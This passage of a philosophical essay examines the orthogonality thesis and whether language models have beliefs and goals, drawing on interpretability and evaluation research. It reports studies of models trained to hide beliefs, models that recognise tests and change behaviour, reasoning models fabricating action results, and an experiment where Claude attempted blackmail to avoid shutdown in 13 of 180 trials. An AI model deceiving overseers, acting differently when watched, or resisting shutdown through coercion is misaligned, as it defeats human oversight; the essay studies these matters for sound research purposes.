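High performance may not even require consistency. Altair notes that many policies could tend to move the world up a ranking of outcomes without coming close to meeting von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. Even if competition eliminated the inconsistent policies, the remaining ones could still produce their consistent choices in any of the three ways.

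The theorem about world models doesn't help here either, because it assumes the part that corresponds to a desire. Its agents receive a goal as an input, separate from everything they have learned, and an observer recovers their world model by changing the goal and seeing what they do. These agents pass the changed-reward test by definition. A machine whose target is spread through the rest of its policy has no separate goal input, and no existing theorem shows that it would gain one by becoming more capable.

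## Whether intelligence brings its own goals

Even if a machine can be very capable without separate beliefs and desires, its intelligence might still limit what it pursues. Some philosophers think that anyone who understands morality well enough must be moved to act on it. Others think that knowledge and values develop together, so some levels of intelligence are incompatible with some sets of values.

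### Moral facts in a world model

According to the no-belief defence, even if true moral beliefs motivate whoever holds them, they cannot motivate a system that has no beliefs. This fully answers the objection in the case of the two-line cleaning robot, which represents nothing about right or wrong.

The no-belief defence is harder to apply to a machine that could plan for almost any goal. If the theorem about general agents applies to such a machine, its choices must reflect a great deal of information about the world, including what people think is wrong. If moral facts exist and partly explain what people do, the machine may have information about those facts too. Anyone using the defence then has to explain why this information would not motivate the machine.

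He could insist that the information isn't a belief, but his opponent can reply that grasping a moral fact motivates, whatever we call the state involved. He could also stipulate that nothing in the machine both represents a moral fact and motivates, but whether such a machine can be highly intelligent is what they disagree about.

Yudkowsky gives a better answer on Arbital, where he describes a paperclip maximiser that deals only in questions of fact. If the machine takes a person apart for raw material, it isn't disagreeing with anyone about the value of human life, because it never calculates that value. If it rewrites its own program, it picks the version that would lead to the most paperclips, without checking whether the new version is justified.

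Information about morals can still affect the plans of a machine that only maximises paperclips, but only by helping it predict what people will do. Suppose a cruel plan would make 100 paperclips, but outraged people would prevent it half the time, while a kinder plan would certainly make 90. The expected numbers are 50 and 90, so the machine chooses the kinder plan. If it finds a way to carry out the cruel plan in secret, the numbers become 100 and 90, and it chooses the cruel one.

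The forum essay *Emergent morality in AI weakens the orthogonality thesis* accepts that the argument from questions of fact seems strong for a machine's final goal, but considers it weak for how the machine pursues that goal. This has some merit, because a machine that depends on people has a reason to treat them acceptably. But that reason lasts only as long as the dependence, and the orthogonality thesis is about final goals.

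### Whether such a machine would understand morality

Someone who thinks moral knowledge necessarily motivates can reply that a machine unmoved by wrongness has not fully understood wrongness. Arbital calls the underlying view "universalist moral internalism". Philosophers usually use "moral internalism" for a weaker view, roughly that people who call an act right are partly reporting their own motivation. A paperclip maximiser that never calls anything right is consistent with this weaker view.

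Arbital's answer is that the machine could predict with extreme accuracy what people will say and think about morality, and be no worse at any other prediction. Bostrom similarly says that even if some moral facts motivate everyone who fully comprehends them, an agent could plan impeccably and still lack some faculty needed to comprehend them fully.

A theatre manager with no sense of humour could still fill his theatre if he could predict exactly which jokes would make an audience laugh, though he may be missing something about jokes. If full moral understanding is like a sense of humour, a machine could lack it at any level of intelligence in Bostrom's sense. To refute the orthogonality thesis, an opponent would have to name a task of prediction or planning that the machine would do badly without such understanding.

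This is a good reply, but it doesn't depend on the absence of beliefs. Yudkowsky's machine has many facts, but they don't motivate it because facts alone do not rank its options. That is close to the Humean theory of motivation, which Bostrom did not want to rely on. The reply requires much less than the full theory, though, because Bostrom's argument requires only that one kind of system could store a moral fact without being motivated by it.

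### The man who ignores future Tuesdays

Bostrom's reply also depends on his narrow definition of intelligence, which he defended with Parfit's example of a man indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. The man cares equally about every other part of his future, and when a Tuesday comes, he minds that day's pain as much as anyone would. But when he plans ahead, he always prefers agony on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day. He has no theory that makes Tuesdays special, and Parfit calls his indifference "a bare fact".

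Bostrom accepts that the man may be irrational in a "normatively thicker" sense, one that also judges a person's ends, but he prefers his own narrower concept because it is more useful for predicting what a powerful system will do. Such predictions require knowing how well the system plans, and a system can have an enormous influence on the world without being reasonable by anyone's standards.

Danaher complained in *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* that Bostrom had settled the matter by definition. He also suggested that a very good planner might be unable to sustain the indifference, because it might clash with the man's other desires, his beliefs about his own future, or some principle of choice that requires concern for his future self.

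For example, the man pays £10 on Monday to move his dental treatment from Wednesday, when it would hardly hurt, to Tuesday, when it will be agony. Once the agony starts, he pays another £200 to stop and come back on Wednesday, so he has spent £210 to get the appointment he already had.

On Monday, a good planner would foresee the £200 loss. He could avoid it by giving up his indifference, but he could also book a Tuesday appointment that he can't cancel, which would save the money and give him exactly what he wants on Monday. So skill at planning can help him manage his strange preference without removing it. The example favours Bostrom, although Danaher is right that a definition could not have shown this. Danaher said he had no idea whether a superintelligent machine could have this indifference.

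A system with no beliefs or desires could not have conflicts between them. But if its policy is to pay £10 on Monday and £200 on Tuesday, it loses as much money as a system that has beliefs and desires would. If the losses from inconsistency are large enough to rule out some goals, they will rule them out for Bostrom's alien system as well.

### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the narrow definition creates a problem for the usual argument that AI could destroy humanity. As they reconstruct it, that argument has two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means general intelligence (the full range of human mental abilities and more) in the first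 and instrumental intelligence (the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal) in the second.

Müller and Cannon argue that people can reflect on their goals, so a machine that greatly exceeded human abilities should be able to do the same. A person brought up to count grains of sand, for example, could come to ask whether it was worth doing, and stop. Anyone who denies that the machine would change its goals must hold that it could not reflect on them, that it would not, that it would never revise them as a result, or that it would revise them but not act on the revision. Müller and Cannon object that people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

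They find it unclear where the danger comes from if the first premise is only about instrumental intelligence. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go, plays at a superhuman level but has no information about anything beyond the board.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answered that all intelligence can be instrumental. He agrees that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its final goal, but argues that its current goal is the only standard it has for judging alternatives. A paperclip maximiser that considered preserving ecosystems instead would work out which goal led to more paperclips, and would nearly always keep its old one. It would switch if, for example, a stronger machine offered to maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips in return and threatened to destroy every paperclip it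 could find if the maximiser refused.

Müller and Cannon ask why a Go-playing machine could work out that it can't win if someone switches it off, but not that killing all humans has negative utility. Häggström distinguishes being able to consider a claim from being able to conclude that it is true. For example, more intelligence makes an agent less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. If "negative utility" means fewer games won, the claim about killing all humans is false for this machine, other things being equal. If it means more violations of the Ten Commandments, the machine may accept the claim without changing what it does.

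A moral realist will say that neither translation captures what "wrong" means. Häggström therefore argues that for an objective morality to redirect the machine, there must be moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn them, and any such agent that knows them must act on them. He calls this the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts that it is true, but concedes that if it is, most of his argument about reflection fails. He also admits that his argument is somewhat circular, because he assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal of making paperclips, which his opponents dispute.

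Müller and Cannon are right that general intelligence includes the ability to question a goal. But this ability does not determine what a machine will conclude, and they have no argument that knowing the moral truth would force it to act on that truth.

Müller and Cannon's objection may not apply to Bostrom's alien system. A machine whose target is spread through everything it has learned might have no representation of that target to reflect on. It would then keep the target however intelligent it became, but by their standard it would lack an ability that every thoughtful person has.

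### Values that develop with knowledge

Müller and Cannon treat reflection as something an intelligent agent does to values it already has. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that values are part of intelligence from the start. Living things must keep repairing and feeding themselves, and natural selection eliminates those that fail. It also favours animals with internal mechanisms that reject a bad action before it kills them. An animal that spits out a bitter berry, for example, avoids being poisoned. The psychologist Donald Campbell called such mechanisms "vicarious selectors", because they stand in for natural selection.

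Mechanisms that evolved later let an animal respond to harm sooner. An animal that feels a thorn can pull back, and one that recognises a thorn bush can avoid the pain. Heylighen concludes that prediction and valuation are inseparable. A foul smell is unpleasant and also predicts illness, and vision picks out dangers and opportunities while largely ignoring everything else.

Heylighen also has an argument that applies to machines. In chess, with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, there are 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible games. The real world has no such limit. An agent that first built a neutral picture of its surroundings and then evaluated every consequence of every action would never act. This is a version of the *frame problem*, the difficulty of working out what is relevant without checking everything. Heylighen argues that values solve it by filtering out most possibilities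 in advance.

He argues that a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips would lack this filter. It would have to list every possible obstacle, including hurricanes, termites and rust, and then work out how the remedies interact. For example, replacing wood with metal stops termites but increases the risk of rust. He therefore rejects the orthogonality thesis for real-world intelligence.

The huge numbers do mean that an intelligent machine needs shortcuts, but the shortcuts can all serve one goal. The chess network that learned to predict Stockfish's estimates can choose strong moves without examining the positions that might follow. Its predictions serve as a relevance filter, and they all estimate the chance of winning. A paperclip maximiser could likewise learn to watch for rust because it had lost paperclips to rust. Heylighen accepts that shortcuts work in particular fields but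 doubts that they transfer to others. If he is right, the machine will need many shortcuts, but it still won't need many final goals.

Heylighen also argues that AI systems will not want to dominate people, because human-like reasoning does not imply a human-like desire for power. Here he assumes that intelligence and motivation can vary independently. His two claims are consistent if a system's values depend on how it came about, so that competition shapes the values of organisms and usefulness to people shapes those of machines. But then a system's history limits its goals, and high intelligence may not limit them at all.

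Heylighen's account has mixed consequences for the no-belief defence. It makes Bostrom's system seem less alien, because a smell that both predicts and repels is like Millikan's pushmi-pullyu representations, and Heylighen thinks intelligence normally works this way. But it also makes the system's target harder to choose, because if values determine what a system notices and learns, an engineer can't give it a new target and expect all its old knowledge to be useful. In a small example of this, the Leela chess network became a weaker player when researchers trained it only on puzzles.

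### Goals under selection

Competition might also narrow the range of goals once AIs exist. *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* argues that AIs that don't make paperclips would gradually displace those that do, because they spend no resources on paperclips. The essay compares giving an AI an initial goal to balancing a pencil on its point, where the pencil may stay up for a long time but will not right itself after it falls.

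Even a small overhead would matter if it lasted. Suppose two AIs start out equal, but making paperclips puts one of them a further 1% behind in every round of expansion. After 500 rounds, it will have 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, of what its rival has.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues that training, self-modification and competition would not plausibly produce a brilliant paperclip maximiser, though it accepts that one is possible. Nor does it expect intelligent machines to be kind. "Paperclip" is a concept for objects on a human scale, and a machine whose understanding of physics keeps changing would have to keep translating the concept into new terms. Rivals that valued intelligence for its own sake would not have this extra work. Following the philosopher Nick Land, the essay predicts that machines will come to value as ends what they first pursued as means, above all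 greater intelligence.

Bostrom's own paper gives this some support. He notes that an agent has a reason to delete part of its utility function if that part takes a lot of resources to store and is unlikely ever to affect a decision.

The usual reply is that a paperclip maximiser can do research and gather resources exactly as its rivals do, then make its paperclips when the competition is over. Keeping the goal in the meantime takes only some memory and translation. If that used up a millionth of the machine's resources each round, it would still have 99.95% of what its rival had after 500 rounds. The essay answers that the real test is whether a goal survives reflection and new ways of understanding the world. This may be so, but nobody has measured the resources needed to preserve a goal through those changes.

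The human evidence is also less clear than the essay suggests. People use birth control, build monasteries and launch rockets, none of which looks like a direct attempt to have more descendants. This shows that intelligent creatures can abandon the goals evolution gave them. But monasteries and rockets are very different projects, so human goals seem to have diversified rather than converged on intelligence as a goal. A commenter added that ants are very successful without much intelligence.

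The essay acknowledges that its argument is weakest if one machine defeats all its rivals early and keeps its goal, but argues that ruling alone would still be hard because the machine would have to repair itself, control its descendants and anticipate new threats. Skill at planning would help with these problems, but a machine can use that skill without valuing it for its own sake.

A machine can also protect its goal. Bostrom argues that nearly any agent has a reason to keep its final goals, because a future self with different goals would do less to achieve the present ones. Arbital illustrates this with Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he would foresee the murders. To protect its goals this way, an agent must predict the effect of a change and compare it with what it wants now. A system with nothing like beliefs or desires might be unable to do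 this, so its target could change more easily under selection than a planner's would.

### Christiano's doubt

A system may not be able to protect every goal equally well. Arbital reports, with the caution "if we're quoting him correctly", that Paul Christiano gives some significant probability, though not the highest, to only certain goals being able to stay stable when a powerful system with limited resources reflects on itself. One possible reason is that a system that retrains its own parts has to check the results, and it may be able to do this well only for goals defined directly on its sensory data. For example, a machine could easily check whether a new part of itself increased the number of diamonds that a camera reported, but it would be much harder to check whether the part served the goal of there being more diamonds, whatever the camera showed.

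In the comments on the article, Christiano describes how selection could operate inside a single machine. A powerful agent may contain many processes, some of which spread just because they are good at spreading. An agent with an overarching goal would have to keep suppressing those processes, while one with simple values could avoid that effort by letting its character drift.

Human values might be among the goals that fail this test. Christiano thought they were more likely to fail it than a goal of making paperclips, and he expected most plausible failures of the orthogonality thesis to be bad news. On his view, a machine might be unable to keep a good goal that its makers had managed to give it, whereas the reflective machine Müller and Cannon describe might give up a cruel goal for a better one.

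Arbital cites mathematical designs for self-modifying agents that can keep any utility function. As of early 2017, the most recent designs needed computing time that grew roughly doubly exponentially with the size of the statements they reasoned about. If that meant 2 to the power of 2ⁿ steps, a statement of size 10 would take about 10³⁰⁸ steps. Arbital asks why efficient versions should exist for only a few favoured goals. That is a fair challenge to anyone who is sure there is such a limit, but Christiano claimed only that there might be one.

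### What could exist and what tends to appear

Defenders of the orthogonality thesis can answer most of these objections by distinguishing what could exist from what a given process tends to produce. Even if evolution, training or competition heavily favoured a few goals, a superintelligent machine with some other goal would still be possible. The selection-pressure essay concedes this, and Heylighen's account of how organisms got their values does not contradict it.

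A defender who says the orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible can't then use it to predict what goals machines will have. The forum essay *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* complains of a "switcheroo" in which an argument for a theoretical possibility makes hostile AI seem more likely than the argument can show. Defenders also told a reader of the Arbital article that circular preferences don't count as goals. He warned that if they exclude every goal that turns out not to suit an intelligent agent, the thesis becomes true by definition.

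A machine that revises its goal can settle on almost any goal if the orthogonality thesis is right, but on only one if the Moral Realism Tall Order is right. Häggström credits Stuart Armstrong with a middle position, that there might be a limited number of goals on which the machine could settle. Designers could then influence its final goal by choosing its initial one, but they could not make it keep just any goal they chose.

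The appeal to possibility is a weaker answer to Christiano's doubt than to the other objections. If no efficient machine could keep a certain goal while improving itself, that would limit what can exist for long in the physical world, not just what is likely to appear.

The appeal is also less useful for the no-belief defence than for the thesis in general. An engineer who can replace a utility function can show that a goal is possible by writing it in, whatever goals training tends to produce. But when a system's target is mixed in with everything it has learned, the target comes from the process that formed the system, so showing that the system could have a particular goal requires finding a process that would produce that goal.

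## Language models as a test case

Language models are among the most capable general systems yet built, and nobody designed them with separate parts for beliefs and desires. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. A program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. If any existing machine has the alien constitution Bostrom imagined, it may well be a language model.

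### Training, network and character

Someone who asks what a language model wants could mean the target of its training, a tendency of the trained network, or the aim of the character whose words the network produces.

Developers first train the network to predict text. The loss for each token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. Developers then train the network further by rewarding answers that people rate highly or that solve a task. Like the two-line robot, the finished network runs without calculating any loss or reward, so we can't conclude that it wants accurate predictions or high rewards.

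A tendency of the network, such as agreeing with the user, appears in most contexts, whereas a character's aim may last only a few lines. If a user asks for a scene in which a customer haggles with a shopkeeper, the network writes the customer's lines to push the price down and the shopkeeper's to push it up. Each character's aim explains that character's lines, but neither aim explains the network's output as a whole.

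### Simulators and their characters

In the essay *Simulators* (2022), a writer using the name janus argued that a network trained only to predict text is a simulator. It can produce characters with goals without having those goals, much as the laws of physics govern a man running for a bus without sharing his goal of catching it. What people will write next depends on what they believe and want, so a good predictor has to model both. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) restates this view and concludes that saying a language model "cannot" do something means only that nobody has yet found a character, produced by that model, who can.

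Shanahan and colleagues developed the idea in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023). They concluded that with a chatbot "it is role-play all the way down", and no real speaker lies underneath the roles. But they also noted that the distinction between playing a role and meaning what is said matters less once a character can send emails. It makes little difference to someone who receives a threatening email whether anything meant the threat.

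The simulator view still fits networks trained only on prediction. It fits chatbots less well, because further training ties the network to one character, usually called the Assistant. Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic compared the two kinds of network in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), using a method that shows which words a network is ready to use. In one prompt, a user mentions taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and adds that the pain has gone. In the chatbot, the words "unsafe" and "dangerous" were active while it was still processing the user's sentence. In the prediction-only network, words like "pain" and "feels" were active instead. When the chatbot played another character, "fictional" and "disclaimer" were often active at the start of its turn, which never happened in the other network.

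The Assistant therefore seems to be more than just one role among many, although Gurnee and colleagues also cite evidence that networks represent it using much the same mechanisms they use for fictional characters.

The simulator view offers Bostrom limited support. His argument requires a system with a goal in the world, and a pure simulator would have none, though it might be very capable and have no desires of its own. The characters it simulates do have goals, but the network models them on people, so their beliefs and desires are human-like.

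### Reading beliefs from a network

If a network has beliefs, its internal state should differ between statements it takes to be true and statements it takes to be false. Researchers have looked for this difference in its *activations*, the numbers it calculates while processing text. One method trains a probe on the activations for statements that people have labelled true or false. Another uses no labels and looks for a pattern that takes opposite values for a statement and its negation.

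The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann criticised both methods in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). They found that a probe trained on ordinary statements could fail on the same statements with "not" added. They also pointed out that negating a statement reverses other properties besides its truth, such as whether most people would accept it, so a probe might be detecting popular opinion. They did not conclude that language models have no beliefs, because a network might predict text better if it kept track of what is true.

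Later detectors have similar trouble. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to hide a belief, each of which gave answers that contradicted its written reasoning. When prompts gave ordinary models a reason to lie, all four detectors did better on more capable models. On the 13 trained models, every detector that relied on activations or token probabilities did much worse. A judge that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 (guessing would score 0.5), but this was partly because the researchers had confirmed the hidden beliefs by reading the same kind of reasoning. Cooney concluded that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

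This result is about detectors, and the test makes sense only if the 13 models have beliefs to detect. To learn whether a network uses the information that a probe finds, researchers also have to change that information, as with game-playing networks.

### Concepts that a network can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues studied activations in language models with a tool they call the Jacobian lens. For each token, the lens finds the pattern of activations that, averaged over many texts, makes the network more likely to produce that token now or later. Researchers can then see which patterns are active, or swap one for another without changing the other activations.

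Researchers gave Anthropic's model Claude the words "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The pattern for "spider" became active, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar prompts, replacing the pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the matching answer 70% of the time.

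To test whether one pattern could serve many purposes, as a belief can, the researchers replaced the model's internal pattern for "France" with the one for "China" in questions about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the answer for China each time. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled their strength. The swaps often failed, but merely confusing the network would rarely produce the one answer that fitted the new concept. Most failures occurred where the original pattern was already weak.

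In one experiment, a language model used the same information in two different ways. The researchers gave it a passage in Spanish that never named its language, and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the activations. The model then said the language was French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. The network therefore has a reusable state that functions much like a belief that the passage is in Spanish (or French, after the swap). It also has some separate mechanism that uses the same fact only to produce more Spanish, as a bee might use its mark on a map only to fly to the nectar.

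The patterns that the lens finds never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in activations. When the researchers suppressed the strongest ones, accuracy on questions that needed an unstated intermediate step fell close to zero, while the model classified text and answered multiple-choice questions almost as well as before. It also still did fairly well at school mathematics problems if it wrote out its working, apparently because written text can partly replace an internal store of facts. Anthropic therefore overstated the result when it wrote, in a summary for general readers, that Claude had "lost its higher-order cognitive functions".

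These results are the best evidence so far that language models contain something like beliefs, but they come from the company that makes the models. The lens also finds only concepts with a one-token name, and it doesn't show how the concepts fit together. If "spider", "legs" and "eight" are all active, we don't know what the network represents as having eight legs. A belief must be true or false, and a concept by itself is neither. The Spanish passage comes closer to a belief because the context supplies which text is supposed to be in Spanish.

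None of this depends on whether the model is conscious, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on that question. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) discuss it in their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, which they wrote after several exchanges with one of the Anthropic researchers.

### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

The best-known evidence for desires in language models comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and showed them in pairs to 23 models. They asked each model which state of the world it would prefer and told it to reply with only "A" or "B". They repeated the question several times for each pair, in both orders, to estimate the probability that the model would choose one outcome over the other.

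They then looked for utilities that would explain these probabilities. In their analysis, an outcome's utility varies from one occasion to the next around a mean μ, with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. Suppose three outcomes have means of 2, 1 and 0, each with a variance of 0.5. The model should choose the first over the second 84% of the time, the second over the third 84% of the time, and the first over the third 98% of the time. If it usually chose the third over the first, no set of means could fit all three results.

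The fit improved as models became larger. Circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, fell below 1% of triples in the largest models, compared with the 25% expected from random choice. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results, and a probe could recover the utilities from their activations more accurately. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

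Some of the fitted values were disturbing. OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, appeared to value one life in Japan about as much as ten in the United States. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny such a preference if someone asks it directly. They treat the pattern across many choices as a better guide to the model's values than the denial, but both are outputs of the model, and it isn't obvious why the choices should count for more.

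The format of the questions is one reason for doubt. A model that may answer only "A" or "B" can't decline or call two lives equal. If it always picks the first option, averaging over both orders makes it look indifferent, although it may just have a habit of answering "A". The simulator view provides another reason. The utilities of different models became more alike as the models grew, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because developers train them on overlapping text. The fitted function might then describe the preferences of a typical character in that text more than anything the network pursues.

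A more basic problem is that a consistent ranking need not be a desire. A larger model would also give more consistent answers about which of two mountains is higher, but that would not show that it wanted high mountains. Its choices between outcomes might come from stable opinions about which is better. Such opinions are beliefs, and Bostrom hoped to avoid the question of whether beliefs of this kind motivate whoever holds them.

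Gurnee and colleagues found pairs of outcomes on which Claude had a clear preference, for example between better animal welfare and cheaper food. They then wrote the start of its answer so that it had already chosen the option it liked less. The pattern for "BUT" became strongly active, yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for that option. When they made it start with a false statement, or with a choice that plainly didn't suit the person in question, it argued for the mistake only 3% of the time and otherwise corrected itself or stopped. The preferences therefore influenced what the model did next much less than its factual knowledge did, which counts against calling them desires.

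The preferences might matter more when a model acts than when it talks. Very few of the choices in *Utility Engineering* had any consequences, even imaginary ones that the model could later observe.

### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

Longer tasks give a different impression of how coherent language models are. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether a model that goes wrong does so in the same way each time, as it would if it were steadily pursuing the wrong goal. They divided its error into two parts:

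error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one, and variance is how much its results differ between attempts. They call the share of the error due to variance *error-incoherence*.

Suppose someone tells several agents to set a room to 20 degrees, and each tries many times:

| Temperatures the agent sets | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
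|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 23 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 20 and 24 equally often | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0.5 |
| 17 and 23 equally often | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1 |

The first agent behaves as if its goal were 23 degrees. No single wrong target explains what the last one does.

Hägele and colleagues gave models science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually at least 30 times each. The longer a model spent reasoning or acting, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. The difficulty of the questions does not fully explain this, because a model's longer attempts at the same question were much less consistent than its shorter ones, although about as many were correct.

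Model size had a mixed effect on consistency. Within one family of models, larger ones made more consistent mistakes on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their mistakes were at least as inconsistent as those of smaller models, though that trend was noisy. In a simpler experiment, the researchers trained networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, which means they learned the right target sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently.

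The results weaken the expectation that more intelligent systems will automatically pursue a goal more single-mindedly. They don't show that the models have no goals. The agent that sets 17 and 23 degrees equally often may be aiming for 20 and doing it badly. Averaging several attempts reduces variance without changing bias. If variance makes up 80% of the error, averaging four attempts cuts the variance to a quarter and its share of the error to 50%. An agent can't average actions it can take only once, but it can check its work along the way, and Hägele and colleagues expect other kinds of error correction to help too.

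Their tasks all had correct answers, and they believe the models' training had rewarded roughly the right things. They worry that if training rewarded the wrong thing, bias would increasingly dominate as models improved, because a very capable model would reliably do what its training had rewarded.

They also give a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. Only a tiny proportion of the ways a complicated system could change over time optimise any fixed quantity. This is true, but training doesn't choose among those ways at random, and a system can optimise something well enough to matter without doing it perfectly.

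Hägele and colleagues' findings are compatible with those of *Utility Engineering* because the two studies measured different things. *Utility Engineering* measured choices answered with a single letter, while Hägele and colleagues measured work that takes hundreds of steps. A person can also rank holidays very consistently and still book one badly.

### How hard a model tries

Neither study separates a weak goal from a lack of skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to do so by measuring how much of its ability a model uses:

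goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its skills allow − random result)

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement was slightly wrong. The researchers first tested how accurately the model could estimate a height when that was its only task, then simulated how tall a tower it could build with that accuracy. If random choices gave 15 cm on average, the simulation gave 18 cm and the model built 17 cm, it would score 2/3. A model that estimated heights poorly would still score 1 if its tower was as tall as its accuracy allowed.

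The models dated from early 2025 or earlier, and most did not fully use their skills. Every model took fewer measurements when height estimation was only one step in a larger task. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and built a poor tower anyway. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little. The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which suggests that the score measures something fairly stable about each model.

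A low score could also mean that a model was serving another goal. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained their models to keep answers short and finish promptly, which conflicts with careful measuring. Their method covers only goals stated in the prompt, whereas Bostrom's thesis is about final goals. More capable models have come out since. The researchers also could not test reasoning models systematically, because these models often made up the results of their own actions.

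*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested an agent's behaviour and probed its activations. The agent performed well when its surroundings changed without making the task harder, and when it had to reach one goal on the way to another. But its behaviour was also affected by irrelevant objects that looked like goals, which a planner with a separate and exact record of its target would have ignored.

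### Explaining what a model does by its motives

Goldstein and Levinstein argued in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) that language models represent the world by the standards of several leading theories, but found the evidence for stable dispositions to act inconclusive. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues argued in *Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies* (2025) that it is a mistake to think of the models mainly as agents, because they are more like libraries or markets, which give people access to what others have learned. That comparison works better for a model that answers questions than for one that spends hours carrying out a task with software tools.

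People who have to explain what such agents do often resort to motives, as the testing organisation METR did in August 2026 after investigating an incident with AI agents. This raises the question of what explaining behaviour by motives commits anyone to.

Saying that an agent broke into a system in order to get a file implies at least that it would have left the system alone if the file had been somewhere else and the agent could have found that out. This is close to the test that Kenton and colleagues proposed for agents, and it requires the agent to have some information about where the file is. But the explanation doesn't require the network to have a separate part that stores the desire for the file. It also doesn't imply that the network would pursue the same thing in its next conversation, because the motive might belong only to the character the network was producing at the time.

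Gurnee and colleagues showed how researchers can test such explanations by changing a model's internal patterns. They put Claude in an invented office, where it learned that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 trials, and in most of them it remarked that the situation looked like a test. When the researchers suppressed the patterns for words such as "fake" and "fictional", Claude almost stopped making such remarks, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 trials. In those 13, it treated the shutdown as a real threat in its written reasoning. In most of the others, it still refused on the ground that blackmail is wrong.

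## What follows for the design of advanced AI

We can know that a system with a certain goal could exist without knowing how to build it. Bostrom made this point in a footnote, and he expected some goals to be harder to build in than others. A superintelligent machine that values only calculating the decimals of pi would probably be easier to make than one that values human welfare.

Armstrong wrote in *General purpose intelligence* that the orthogonality thesis is mainly a warning to designers. Programmers often give a machine exactly the goal they wrote down and realise only later that they wanted something else. They can't count on the machine's intelligence to correct the mistake, so they need ways to check and change its goal. The methods available depend on whether the goal is in a replaceable part of the system, mixed in with everything it has learned, or outside the system in the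 process that selects or trains it.

### Inspecting, editing and testing a target

A designer can read a system's target if it is stored in a separate component. In the calculating cleaning robot, she can look up how much utility each clean room has and change the numbers. She can also see from the utility function that she still needs to test whether "clean" in the robot's world model means what she means by it. If the robot counts a kitchen as clean whenever its camera detects no dirt, it could get the full utility of a clean kitchen by covering the camera.

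A Q-learner or a chess network has no such number to read. The designer can probe the network for signs of a target or watch it in many situations, but her tests cover only the possibilities she has thought of. To change the target, she has to retrain the network, which may damage other skills. For example, a chess network trained only on puzzles became worse at whole games. After retraining, she has to repeat her old tests, because the network may behave differently in situations it used to handle well.

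When the target is outside the system, as in an evolutionary algorithm, the designer can read and edit the whole fitness function. An edit affects only which candidates survive from then on. She has to test the candidates separately, because the fitness function describes what they were selected for, not what they will do in a new environment.

The developers of a language model can read its loss function and reward, which are outside the finished network. A user can easily replace the goal stated in a prompt. But whether the network pursues that goal, and what else it pursues along the way, depends on how training has shaped its parameters. Developers may be able to find this out only by testing.

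Tests are less informative if a model can recognise them. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models can detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour. A heating controller, by contrast, does the same thing at the same temperature whether or not an engineer is watching.

### Selecting for one target and getting another

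*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimised to do from what it optimises for, if anything. The base objective is the standard that training uses. If the trained system itself searches for good options, the standard it searches by is called the mesa-objective ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta").

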